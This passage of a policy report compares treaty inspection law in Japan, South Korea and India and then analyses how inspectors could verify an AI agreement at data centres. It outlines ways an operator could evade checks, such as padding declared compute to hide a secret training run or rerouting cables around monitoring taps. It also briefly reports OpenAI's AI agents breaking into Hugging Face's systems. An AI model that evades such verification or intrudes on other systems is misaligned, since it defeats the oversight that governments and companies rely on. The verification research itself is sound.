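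India's manual is more specific, requiring escorts to protect the plant's confidential information and to consult its staff before answering an inspector's request for clarification. At a Schedule 2 plant, inspectors may normally see storage areas, feed lines, control equipment, waste treatment and the outside of the reaction vessels. They must negotiate access to anything else under the rules on managed access, unless the OPCW and India have already settled it in an agreement for that plant. At a Schedule 3 or unscheduled plant, inspectors need the Indian escorts' agreement even to see records.

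Section 44 of the Indian Act punishes the disclosure of confidential information that the National Authority or an enforcement officer has obtained, again with one year to life in prison. This would deter an Indian escort from selling a company's formula. It doesn't clearly cover what an OPCW inspector saw, and the inspector has the same immunities as a diplomat in any case, so the company would have to depend on the OPCW to discipline the inspector or waive the immunity.

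India's ban on sending samples abroad also protects secrets, because a foreign laboratory could learn a great deal about a manufacturing process from a few millilitres of its product. But the Convention allows the OPCW to have samples analysed away from the site in laboratories it has approved. If inspectors needed a second opinion from outside India, section 19(7) would therefore block an analysis that the Convention allows. The US Senate set the precedent by imposing a similar ban when it approved the Convention in 1997.

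### The inspection record

Japan has received about 380 OPCW inspections in the 28 years since the Convention took effect, an average of 13 or 14 a year. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry reports that all of them went ahead "without problems". Inspectors made 12 of the 17 inspections in 2025 on four trips that each covered three sites. One of the 17 included sample analysis, for the first time in six years, and NITE analysed the samples in parallel to check the inspectors' results.

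Japan has complained about the burden of inspections. In 2020 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry reported about 20 inspections a year, each taking roughly two weeks with preparation, and called for a review of the system. It also argued at the OPCW for more efficient inspections, and Japan has accepted the three-site trips since 2023, according to the ministry's 2025 briefing. These trips reduce travel for the OPCW, but each factory still has to prepare for its own visit.

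The inspection totals for South Korea and India are harder to establish. The OPCW (2011) announced that it completed its 2,000th inspection of a declared chemical facility worldwide on 21 April 2011, at an industrial plant in South Korea. India's Act took effect only on 1 July 2005, although the Convention had been in force since April 1997. In the eight years between, inspectors at a private Indian plant depended on the owner's cooperation or on whatever pressure the government could apply under other laws.

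There is no well-known case of a company in any of the three countries refusing OPCW inspectors. Most disagreements are probably too small to become public. In India, if the escorts and inspectors can't settle a question about access during the visit, the inspectors record it in their report and the OPCW takes it up with the National Authority. Japan's account of its record doesn't show how often companies objected before agreeing to a compromise, and the ministry had little reason to publish that.

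Declared plants also have little reason to refuse, because they expect inspectors, get several days' notice and usually have nothing to hide. Their cooperation is much weaker evidence of how an undeclared company would respond to a sudden visit.

### Challenge inspections

OPCW inspectors make routine visits to declared plants. A member state that suspects a violation can also ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection of any facility or location in another member state, declared or not. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection within twelve hours if three-quarters of its members vote against it. No member state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect.

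The inspected state can't refuse, and must provide access within the perimeter of the site, but it negotiates how much the inspectors see at each place. This rule is in Part X of the Convention's Verification Annex, reprinted in *Implementation of Geneva Conventions Act, 2012* (2012) on acts.co.za, a South African legal database. The state may cover equipment, remove papers or log off computers. Part X also allows it to take account of its constitutional obligations on property rights, searches and seizures. A state whose constitution required a warrant could therefore limit access without breaking the Convention, but it would have to make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way. The IAEA's Additional Protocol has no such clause, so a state that lacked the legal power to enter would have to argue that it was "unable" to provide access.

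Japan's Act would allow a challenge inspection under its power to enter "other places", though it doesn't use the term "challenge inspection". Under the Convention, the state that requested a challenge inspection may send an observer, and Article 30(2) of the Act lets a person appointed by another member state observe the inspectors at work. A company that keeps the observer out is liable to the same 300,000 yen fine.

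Section 19(2) of India's Act expressly allows challenge inspections at "any Facility or location", and section 19(3) allows an observer. The Hindu's *Act One* notes that an enforcement officer must go too. An amendment let the government appoint its own officers to this role, alongside the National Authority's. The newspaper dates the amendment to 2010, but according to the text of the Act, a 2012 statute made the change. The National Authority negotiates managed access and must also counter "any frivolous or defamatory request" from another state.

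Section 4 of India's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (NACWC, 2000) lets the government deny an inspection of a chemical weapons production facility if it considers the visit to be against India's national security or economic interests. The Convention contains no such exception, so using this veto would put India in breach. The veto covers only plants built to make chemical weapons, and only the government can use it, so a private pesticide maker can't rely on section 4 to turn inspectors away. American law gives the president a wider veto, over any facility in the United States where an inspection might threaten national security.

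### Does India object to inspectors or to unequal treaties?

Indian governments have long argued that they reject the NPT because it allows five states to have nuclear weapons and denies them to everyone else. On this view, India would accept inspectors under rules that applied equally to all states.

India's conduct under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the training manual calls "universal, non-discriminatory", supports the argument that India does not simply dislike foreign inspectors. India signed the Convention in January 1993, the day after it opened for signature, and ratified it in September 1996, before the Convention took effect. It then declared a stockpile of chemical weapons and destroyed it under OPCW inspection, finishing in 2009. It also opened private companies to foreign inspectors and set a harsher penalty for refusal than Japan did.

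The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is harder to reconcile with it. That treaty also sets one rule for everyone and provides for inspections of suspected test sites. India refused to sign it in 1996, a few weeks before ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. India objected that the treaty was unequal in effect because the existing nuclear powers could keep their arsenals and improve them without test explosions. The objection has some force, but it also shows that formal equality was not enough for India when its nuclear options were at stake.

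India also admitted inspectors under its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which was far from universal. India therefore did not require equal treatment to admit inspectors, as long as it could keep them out of its weapons plants.

Chemical weapons are an easy test of India's willingness to accept inspectors because India could give them up and keep its nuclear deterrent. A treaty banning the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons would be a better test. India says it would support such a treaty if it were non-discriminatory and effectively verified, which would probably mean inspectors at its enrichment and reprocessing plants. Negotiations have never begun, so no one knows whether India would accept the inspectors in practice.

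### Why most inspections need no warrant in Japan

A statute that authorises entry can still be unconstitutional. In all three countries, this depends mainly on whether the visit is an administrative inspection, which checks whether someone is following the rules, or a criminal search, which gathers evidence to prosecute a suspect. Police normally need a judge's warrant for a criminal search, but courts have generally allowed administrative inspections without one, within limits.

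Article 35 of Japan's constitution protects people's homes, papers and effects against entry, search and seizure without a warrant. The leading case on inspections is the Supreme Court's Kawasaki Minsho ruling of 22 November 1972. A meat trader had refused to show his books to a tax official and was prosecuted under the income tax law, which punished refusal with up to a year in prison or a fine. He argued that the official needed a warrant.

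The Court rejected the government's simplest defence, that Article 35 applies only to criminal procedure. It held that an administrative procedure doesn't escape the article merely because its purpose isn't to prosecute anyone. But it found that this inspection didn't need a warrant, for several reasons:

- its purpose was to assess tax fairly, and it did not normally lead directly to the collection of criminal evidence;
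- the penalty put pressure on the trader to cooperate but was not equivalent to physical force;
- the public interest in collecting tax justified that degree of pressure.

The Court treated the Article 38 right against self-incrimination in much the same way. In 1992 it applied similar reasoning to a law that let officials enter buildings near Narita airport, which radical opponents had attacked. It considered how necessary the entry was, how closely it was connected to criminal evidence, and how direct the compulsion was.

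An OPCW routine inspection is clearly consistent with these rulings, because its purpose is to check a declaration, the penalty is a small fine, and Article 30 doesn't authorise forced entry. The same reasoning would probably protect the IAEA's power of entry, since the penalty there is also only a fine.

A challenge inspection is more difficult because it starts from a suspicion that someone is making chemical weapons, a crime punishable by imprisonment in Japan. The company could argue that the visit is in effect a criminal search, particularly as its staff must answer the inspectors' questions. Article 33, on inspections by Japan's own officials, expressly bars their use for criminal investigation, but Article 30 does not say this. The government could reply that the OPCW is checking whether Japan is complying with the treaty and has no power to prosecute anyone. A 2004 Supreme Court decision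 on tax inspections would help the government. It held that officials may not use their inspection powers as a means of criminal investigation, but that an inspection isn't unlawful merely because they could foresee that its results might later serve as criminal evidence.

### Warrants and notice in South Korea

Article 12 of South Korea's constitution requires a judge's warrant, issued at a prosecutor's request, for arrest, detention, seizure or search. Article 16 protects the home and requires a warrant to search it. Neither article expressly exempts administrative inspections, so the courts have had to decide which inspections count as searches.

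In 2004 the Constitutional Court considered a law that punished suspects for refusing to give fingerprints without good reason. It held that the law didn't breach the warrant requirement, because the penalty put only indirect pressure on suspects and no one could take the prints by force. A law that punishes a company for refusing an inspection works the same way. The prison term for refusing an IAEA inspection increases the pressure, but it doesn't give inspectors the right to enter by force.

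South Korea's Supreme Court distinguishes administrative checks at the border from searches for criminal evidence. In a 2013 case, customs officers had opened a parcel, taken a sample and found drugs. The Court held that this was an administrative check on imports and needed no warrant. In 2017, it held that customs officers did need a warrant when they opened a particular consignment and took possession of its contents as part of a drugs investigation, because this was a search and seizure for criminal evidence. A Korean official who used an OPCW escort visit to seize documents for a prosecution could likewise need a warrant.

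South Korea's Framework Act on Administrative Investigations, passed in 2007, adds rules for ordinary inspections. An agency may investigate only where a law provides for it, unless the person cooperates voluntarily. It must normally give written notice at least seven days beforehand, but it can skip advance notice if evidence might disappear. On-site visits should normally be between sunrise and sunset or during business hours. If taking samples causes the occupier a loss, the agency must pay compensation, whereas samples are free of charge under the Japanese Act. Officials may not disclose what they learn, or use it for another purpose, unless another law allows it.

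The Framework Act's seven-day notice period is longer than the OPCW's minimum of 48 or 120 hours and the IAEA's 24 hours, so a company could argue that an inspection on shorter notice was unlawful. The government could answer that a specific statute takes priority over the Act, that the exception for disappearing evidence may apply, or that the Act excludes certain sensitive diplomatic and security matters. It could also argue that the Act regulates investigations by administrative agencies, and the OPCW and IAEA are not Korean agencies. That last argument would not cover the inspectors' Korean escorts, whose own questions and demands for documents are presumably subject to the Act. Stating the notice period for international inspections in each entry statute would settle the matter.

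### Searches and privacy in India

The Indian constitution has no article on search warrants. In M.P. Sharma v. Satish Chandra (1954), which concerned police searches of a business group, the Supreme Court refused to read into it a right like the Fourth Amendment to the US constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches. In Kharak Singh (1962) the Court struck down police visits to a man's home at night as a violation of personal liberty, but denied that there was a general right to privacy.

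The Court later limited administrative inspection. In District Registrar and Collector v. Canara Bank (2004), it struck down a provision of a state stamp-duty law that let anyone authorised by the tax collector enter premises, including banks, and inspect documents. The Court objected that officials needed no reasonable grounds for a particular inspection, and that the law gave no guidance on whom the collector could authorise.

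In Puttaswamy v. Union of India (2017), nine judges unanimously recognised privacy as a fundamental right and overruled the contrary parts of the two older cases. An intrusion on privacy now needs a basis in law, a legitimate aim and means proportionate to that aim. Puttaswamy did not introduce a general warrant requirement, and in Vijay Madanlal Choudhary (2022) the Court upheld the power of money-laundering investigators to search premises without a magistrate's warrant. It relied on safeguards in the statute, such as the duty to record reasons in writing.

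It is still unclear whether a company can claim a right to privacy, because Puttaswamy based that right on individual dignity. A company does have a right against arbitrary treatment under Article 14, which protects "any person", and its staff have their own privacy rights, for example in their personal messages.

Section 19 of the Chemical Weapons Convention Act would probably survive such a challenge because it identifies the businesses that inspectors may visit, limits visits to the purposes of the Convention and requires an Indian officer to attend. The prison term looks more vulnerable, since a court that found the inspection power proportionate might still object to a mandatory year in prison for a minor obstruction.

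Section 20 is much broader. It allows Indian enforcement officers to enter "any building or place" to check compliance or search people and premises, without needing any grounds for suspicion. This resembles the power at issue in Canara Bank, although the Act at least specifies who these officers are.

The Act treats criminal searches separately. Under section 22, a magistrate can issue a search warrant, or a senior officer who has reason to believe that someone has committed an offence can authorise a search. Section 23 allows authorised officers to enter without a warrant or a senior officer's approval if they have reason to believe that the premises contain goods connected with an offence or evidence of one. They can enter between sunrise and sunset, or at night if they record why waiting for permission would let evidence disappear. They may break down a door if they meet resistance.

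If a pesticide company in Gujarat shut out the OPCW team, its refusal would be an offence, but that alone wouldn't show that there was evidence inside. An enforcement officer might still conclude that the refusal, together with gaps in the company's declaration, gave him reason to believe it was hiding records. He could then force the gate and seize them. The OPCW inspectors have no such power, and if they followed him in, the company would argue that the government had used a criminal search to carry out an inspection. The officer could avoid some of this difficulty by entering under section 20, which allows him to take "such assistance as he considers necessary". That might cover the police, but it isn't clear that it would cover foreign inspectors.

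### Has any court ruled on a foreign inspector?

No court in Japan, South Korea or India appears to have ruled on whether an international inspector may enter private premises against the owner's will. The leading cases concern domestic officials such as tax collectors, customs officers and police. Companies have generally let international inspectors in, which probably explains the lack of cases.

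Those cases didn't have to address foreign inspectors. An occupier can go to court if a tax official exceeds his powers, but can hardly sue an OPCW or IAEA inspector, who has immunity for his official work. A company could argue that the constitution doesn't allow the state to give a coercive power to someone its courts can't control. Requiring a domestic escort partly answers this argument, because the escort can object if the inspectors exceed the treaty, and his own conduct can be challenged in court. South Korea's nuclear law goes furthest by placing IAEA inspectors under the supervision of Korean officials.

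When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, it required the government to obtain a warrant if an owner refuses entry. A routine inspection requires an administrative warrant, and a challenge inspection requires a criminal warrant based on probable cause. A judge therefore reviews the legality of the visit before the inspectors enter. This delays inspections, and the probable-cause standard could block the one that another state most wants.

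A company in Japan that wanted a court ruling on the entry power could refuse entry, accept prosecution and raise Article 35 in its defence, risking a fine of 300,000 yen. An Indian company would be unwise to do the same because refusal can lead to prison, but it could ask a High Court to strike down the entry power without waiting to be prosecuted.

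## What would inspectors need to do at an AI facility?

An IAEA inspector can weigh uranium, and an OPCW inspector can analyse a sample of what a factory makes. A large AI model, by contrast, is a file of numbers, called weights, which a company can copy and store anywhere. The company produces it by running training code over a huge body of data on thousands of specialised chips, often for months. The same chips can then run the finished model for customers. A data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions, so inspectors would have to find out what the chips are doing.

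No treaty yet limits AI development or provides for inspections of AI facilities, but researchers have drafted possible rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, would limit the scale of training and restrict some research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the RAND think tank, gives the example of compulsory tests of whether a model would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction. Under most such rules, inspectors would have to establish which models, data and code an operator had used, and check for undeclared computing in known and hidden data centres.

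*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight detailed proposals and found that seven include on-site inspectors. The proposals involve six main tasks.

| Task | What inspectors see or touch | Secrets at risk | Tried by the end of 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and identifying chips | Server rooms, serial numbers, perhaps chips removed for testing | Size and layout of the facility; chip designs | Needs no new technology, but no AI treaty has used it |
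| Comparing declared use with power and network readings | Electricity supply; cables between chips | Scale and timing of training; with network taps, parts of the data and weights | Mostly on paper |
| Examining training records | Code, data, logs, saved copies of the model | Weights, code, any customer data used in training | Yes, by evaluators whom companies invited |
| Installing or checking monitoring devices | Cameras, seals, meters, security features in the chips | Whatever the device records | Cameras and seals are routine at nuclear plants; devices to monitor AI chips need more development |
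| Interviewing staff | Engineers, preferably without their managers | Anything the engineer knows | Yes, by invitation and with limits |
| Looking for undeclared sites | Satellite images and sales records, then the suspected building | The business of an occupier who may have nothing to do with AI | Researchers have located large data centres from public sources; no one has a treaty right to enter |

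### Counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) works through three example policy goals. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the paper starts with tracking where the chips are. In the simplest version, inspectors visit a data centre, count the chips, look for signs of tampering and set up cameras. They need the count to tell whether the work an operator declares accounts for all its computing capacity.

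*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable". But it also cites a four-level framework for AI audits by Brundage and colleagues, who consider the most demanding level not yet feasible. That level includes short-notice visits, continuous monitoring and destructive testing of sample chips.

If the operator is honest, inspectors could count the chips on an ordinary visit. But a dishonest operator could switch labels or alter a chip, and inspectors might have to take some chips apart to detect this. Taking chips apart destroys expensive hardware and could reveal their design to a rival country's engineers. The manufacturer may be a foreign company with no say in the visit.

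### Accounting for their use

A fictional data centre with 20,000 chips can supply 20,000 × 24 × 60 = 28.8 million chip-hours over 60 days. The operator declares work that used 24 million chip-hours and claims the chips were otherwise idle. The remaining 4.8 million chip-hours are equivalent to 3,333 chips running continuously for 60 days. That is about the smallest operation Baker and colleagues want to cover, which they define as thousands of chips for multiple months. Idle chips draw much less electricity than busy ones, so the operator's claim would be false if the power meter showed full load throughout.

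A cleverer operator would exaggerate the declared work. If the 24-million-hour job needed only 20 million hours, the operator could use the other 4 million for a secret training run without causing a mismatch in the power readings. To catch this, inspectors would have to estimate how efficiently the job could run. They could also repeat parts of it on computers they trust, to check whether the declared code and data produce the declared result. Baker and colleagues list both steps as open problems, because no one has reliable efficiency estimates for this purpose and an operator might design code to fool a partial rerun.

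Network taps would give inspectors more information by intercepting the data that chips exchange, which they could compare with the declared work. But that traffic can include pieces of the model, so Baker and colleagues suggest analysing it confidentially, in small clusters of computers that both sides can physically secure.

### Reading the records and questioning staff

Inspectors may need to see the training code if an agreement restricts research methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a system in which developers submit all the code for a training run and inspectors check it for new methods that the agreement restricts. Inspectors might also run software over the training data to look for AI-generated text if the agreement limits its use. Inspecting code and data exposes more confidential information than inspectors' other tasks, since someone who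 has read both could tell a competitor how to build a similar model.

Reviewing an AI company's records also takes a lot of work. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate, and they spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of them said the agents' output was often wrong or missing key details. Inspectors at an uncooperative company would have just as many records to read, and the company might have written some of them to mislead the inspectors.

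Inspectors could interview engineers, which requires no new technology. An engineer might reveal that a training run is missing from the declaration, or two engineers might give inconsistent accounts of a run. Baker and colleagues point out that the method depends on how well the people involved can lie. Secrets are also hard to protect in an interview, because an escort who stops an engineer from discussing a trade secret may stop her from reporting a violation.

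### Looking for hidden data centres

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. Ten megawatts can power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips. If the fictional operator moved its 3,333 spare chips to a warehouse, they would need only about 3.3 megawatts, so satellites might miss the site.

Sales records can fill part of the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research institute Epoch AI, which identified the facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but knowing the owner does not always reveal where the chips are. A government with access to private records could probably do better, since Epoch AI covered only large facilities.

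Inspectors would need to enter any building they suspect. Six of the eight proposals include challenge inspections, which may take inspectors to a warehouse whose occupier has nothing to do with AI. Smaller forbidden operations could be hidden in more buildings, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to become unworkable before the other parts of an agreement do. They propose tracking every new chip from the factory, which is feasible because only a handful of companies make the advanced ones. If the tracking worked, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when a country joined the agreement. Their analysis leaves out legal and political obstacles.

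### Can remote checks replace visits?

Researchers disagree about how much of this work requires an inspector on site. One argument for remote checks is that they could protect secrets. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) examined several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. They think an ideal system would prove compliance while protecting both sides' most important secrets. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could prove compliance without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. Remote tools can also work continuously, while inspectors are on site only part of the time.

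One such tool is FlashProve, a prototype built by researchers at Anthropic, an American AI company, and their partners. It produces a mathematical proof that a particular model wrote a particular reply, and is designed to let someone check the proof without seeing the weights. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Checking a proof took about 17 seconds, but producing it took about 72 times as much computing per chip as running the model normally. An inspector could ask for proofs of a few randomly chosen replies, but proving them all would be impractical. FlashProve also covers only the running of a finished model, and does not show what other chips in the building are doing.

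Other remote methods are simpler. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes live video inspections, in which company staff show an auditor the server rooms, rack labels and serial numbers. In the United States, the proposed Chip Security Act would require location tracking for exported advanced chips. A House committee passed the bill in 2026, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. Tracking would help find diverted chips, but it wouldn't reveal what they were computing.

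The argument for visits is that someone has to check the devices. The operator holds the camera in a video inspection, and the paper that proposes this method calls it less robust than a visit. It suggests using video to follow up an earlier on-site inspection. A country might also distrust security features that a rival's supplier built into chips. Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet the network taps, and expect that operators could get around chip-based and attached devices until research advances. Even a tap that both sides approved in a laboratory is useless if the operator later reroutes the cables around it, but an inspector in the server room could see the rerouting.

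The argument for visits seems stronger for now. Better devices could reduce how often inspectors come and how much they see, but inspectors would still have to confirm that the operator had installed the devices properly and not tampered with them. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools are not ready. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, since it is much easier to confirm that a building has no power than to work out what its chips are computing. On this view, the new tools would be useful because they would let data centres run again under an agreement.

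Governments might still prefer an agreement without visits. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws a parallel between AI and the 1963 negotiations on banning nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from a distance. An AI agreement could likewise cover only what can be detected through satellites and sales records, but it would then leave out smaller sites.

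### Access by invitation in 2026

Outsiders gained access to leading AI companies in 2026, but only because the companies invited them. On 15 October, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data and details of model architecture. It may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its permission to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of what the company cannot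 share publicly. Treaty inspectors would need much the same information to account for the company's chips.

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that these assessors may receive saved models, source code and training data, depending on what each needs. The terms are narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors may hold substantive conversations only with pre-approved staff unless they involve OpenAI, and that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask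 to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and its choice of assessors but concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment.

In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, agreeing to work with "independent auditors" on whether their systems behave as designed, according to The Standard's *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion*. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had promised to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The Russian state agency Sputnik quoted the statement in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). The accord does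 not give foreign inspectors access.

A government body can also depend on a developer's invitation for access to a model. The UK's AI Security Institute was the only non-American government organisation to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, a newsletter essay.

Under access by invitation, the company chooses its visitors and sets the terms. If OpenAI keeps an assessor away from an engineer, it may face criticism, but it isn't defying a legal power of entry. Under access by right, a treaty fixes what inspectors may see, and domestic law can punish an occupier who refuses. South Korea twice refused inspectors at the laser centre when visits were voluntary, and there was little they could do about it.

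Invited evaluators may see more than treaty inspectors would. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, whereas a government facing inspectors from a rival state would insist on managed access. The 2026 arrangements are therefore a useful trial of reading records and interviewing staff, but only at companies that chose to cooperate. The evaluators also study how models behave and how well safeguards work, rather than whether a country has kept a promise to other countries.

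The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on advanced AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that verification technology would let both countries slow automated AI development without trusting each other naively. Amodo develops such technology, so it has an interest in the idea. The talks give neither country a right to enter the other's data centres. The two governments would first have to agree on a limit worth checking, and then on who could check it.

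## Could inspectors enter an AI facility in these countries today, and what law would be needed?

No law in Japan, South Korea or India gives a foreign inspector the right to enter a data centre and check what its chips are computing. If one of these countries joined an AI treaty tomorrow that promised such inspections, its government would have no legal power to let the inspectors in. South Korea comes closest, because its own officials have been able to enter AI companies' premises since January 2026.

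Private companies own most of the largest sites. SoftBank, a Japanese telecoms company, agreed in March 2025 to buy part of a former Sharp display factory at Sakai, near Osaka, and plans a data centre of about 150 megawatts there. SK Group, a South Korean conglomerate, is building one of about 100 megawatts at Ulsan with Amazon Web Services, an American company. Reliance Industries, an Indian conglomerate, has begun work at Jamnagar in Gujarat on a site it wants to expand to a gigawatt or more. All three would be at least ten times the minimum size that satellites reliably detect, so they are easy to find.

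### What officials may do now

| Law | May the country's own officials enter? | May foreign inspectors accompany them? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan: AI Promotion Act (2025) | No | No provision |
| Japan: personal information law | Yes, to check how a business handles personal data | No provision |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act (in force January 2026) | Yes, if they suspect certain breaches or receive a complaint | No provision |
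| India: Information Technology Act (2000) | Only for limited purposes | One clause might allow it, but only for companies that certify electronic signatures |
| India: Digital Personal Data Protection Act (2023) | No express power | No provision |

Japan's AI Promotion Act contains no power of entry and no penalties, according to the English text in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025). The OECD says the Act came fully into force on 1 September 2025. *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act*, by the American think tank Future of Privacy Forum, calls it an "innovation-first" law. Article 7 requires companies that use AI in their business to cooperate with government measures. A ministry could ask SoftBank to receive foreign visitors under such a measure, but SoftBank would commit no offence by declining. Article 25 lets the government's AI headquarters,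 chaired by the prime minister, ask private companies for help, also with no sanction for refusing.

Article 17 of the Act commits Japan to take an active part in making international norms, and a supplementary provision requires the government to review the Act in light of international trends. Either could lead to an amendment after a treaty, but neither would let inspectors into an AI facility before then.

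An IAEA inspector could enter the Sakai data centre under present law. Article 68(8) of Japan's Reactor Regulation Act covers any place the IAEA designates within the scope of the Additional Protocol, and nothing exempts data centres. But the IAEA would need a reason connected with undeclared nuclear work, its inspectors would have to start by taking environmental samples, and they couldn't ask for an AI model's training logs. Chemical weapons inspectors have a similar right in Japan and, after a challenge request, in India, but only to look for chemical weapons.

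Article 40 of South Korea's AI Basic Act allows the Ministry of Science and ICT to enter a company's site to investigate, examine business records and compel the company to hand over data, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. The ministry can investigate if it suspects a breach of duties on labelling AI-generated content, managing the risks of very large models, or the safety of "high-impact" AI in fields such as healthcare and energy. A report or complaint is also enough to start an investigation, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024).

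Lawmakers gave the clause little thought. The ministry proposed it on 21 November 2024, and a parliamentary subcommittee approved it with the rest of the bill the same day, according to Asia Economy's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed*. The ministry said it needed the power for cases such as deepfake crimes. An aide to one lawmaker complained that the state could now investigate companies whenever it wanted. Asia Economy's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* raised the concern that a competitor could trigger an investigation with a false complaint. The draft decree under the Act later listed cases in which the ministry may skip an investigation, Asia Economy reported. Parliament amended the Act in January 2026, just before it took effect, but Article 40 remains in the list of articles published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026).

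Article 40 gives its power to the ministry's officials. It has no equivalent of Article 98(4) of the Nuclear Safety Act, which names people designated by the IAEA, so a foreign expert could join the officials only if the company agreed. The penalties behind the officials' own power are also weak. The AI Basic Act allows fines of up to 30 million won (about 20,000 US dollars) for ignoring a corrective order, failing to tell users that a service runs on AI, or failing to appoint a local representative. Neither the Future of Privacy Forum nor Shin & Kim lists refusing entry as a ground for a fine. The ministry also planned to defer most investigations and fines for at least a year from January 2026, except in cases of serious social harm, according to the US International Trade Administration.

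The duty on very large models looks like the best hook for an AI inspection, but it applies only to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The hidden cluster described earlier, with 3,333 chips running for 60 days, would fall far short:

1. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In practice a training run might use 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴.
2. The 3,333 chips together do about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.
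3. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds, so the run uses about 7 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is 7% of the threshold, which the cluster would have to run for almost two and a half years to reach. Even a declared data centre with 20,000 of these chips would need nearly five months. The decree also requires the system to use state-of-the-art technology and pose a risk of broad and serious harm.

The Act also regulates businesses that supply AI, not computing as such. In CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the definition of "AI technology" includes hardware, but owning chips creates no duty. An "AI development business operator" develops *and provides* AI systems, so a company that trained a model and kept it for itself could argue that the definition excludes it. Article 4(2) exempts systems that the government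 designates solely for national defence or security.

India has no AI statute. The government's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 rely mainly on existing laws, especially the Information Technology Act. Section 69 of the Act lets the government direct one of its agencies to intercept, monitor or decrypt information in any computer, and whoever is in charge of the computer must help or face up to seven years in prison. The grounds include "friendly relations with foreign States", and the government might argue that complying with an AI treaty qualifies. However, the power is given to Indian agencies and covers information, so it would not clearly let anyone count chips or check cables.

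Section 29 of the same Act lets the official who regulates electronic signatures "or any person authorised by him" access computer systems. That wording could include a foreigner, but since a 2008 amendment the official may act only on a suspected breach of the rules on electronic signatures. Section 80 lets police officers enter and search without a warrant, but only in public places such as hotels and shops.

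India's national cyber-security agency, CERT-In, can demand information from data centres, and its 2022 directions require them to record who hires their services and why, and to keep those records for at least five years. These records would be useful to an inspector, but India has no duty to share them. Once the relevant section of the data protection law takes effect in 2027, the Data Protection Board will be able to summon people and inspect documents. The law doesn't expressly let the Board's staff enter premises, and it forbids them to seize equipment if that would disrupt a business's daily work.

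### Laws that would get in the way

An entry clause alone wouldn't be enough, because someone who helped an inspector might break other laws. South Korea keeps a list of "national core technologies", which includes the design of advanced memory chips and the stacking of memory that AI processors depend on. Since July 2025, a person who takes such technology abroad illegally has faced at least three years in prison and a fine of up to 6.5 billion won. The owner generally needs government approval to export the technology if public money helped fund its development, and must report the export if not. If inspectors at Ulsan wanted to take a few processors to a foreign laboratory for testing, SK would need to know that it could legally hand them over, and a review could take weeks.

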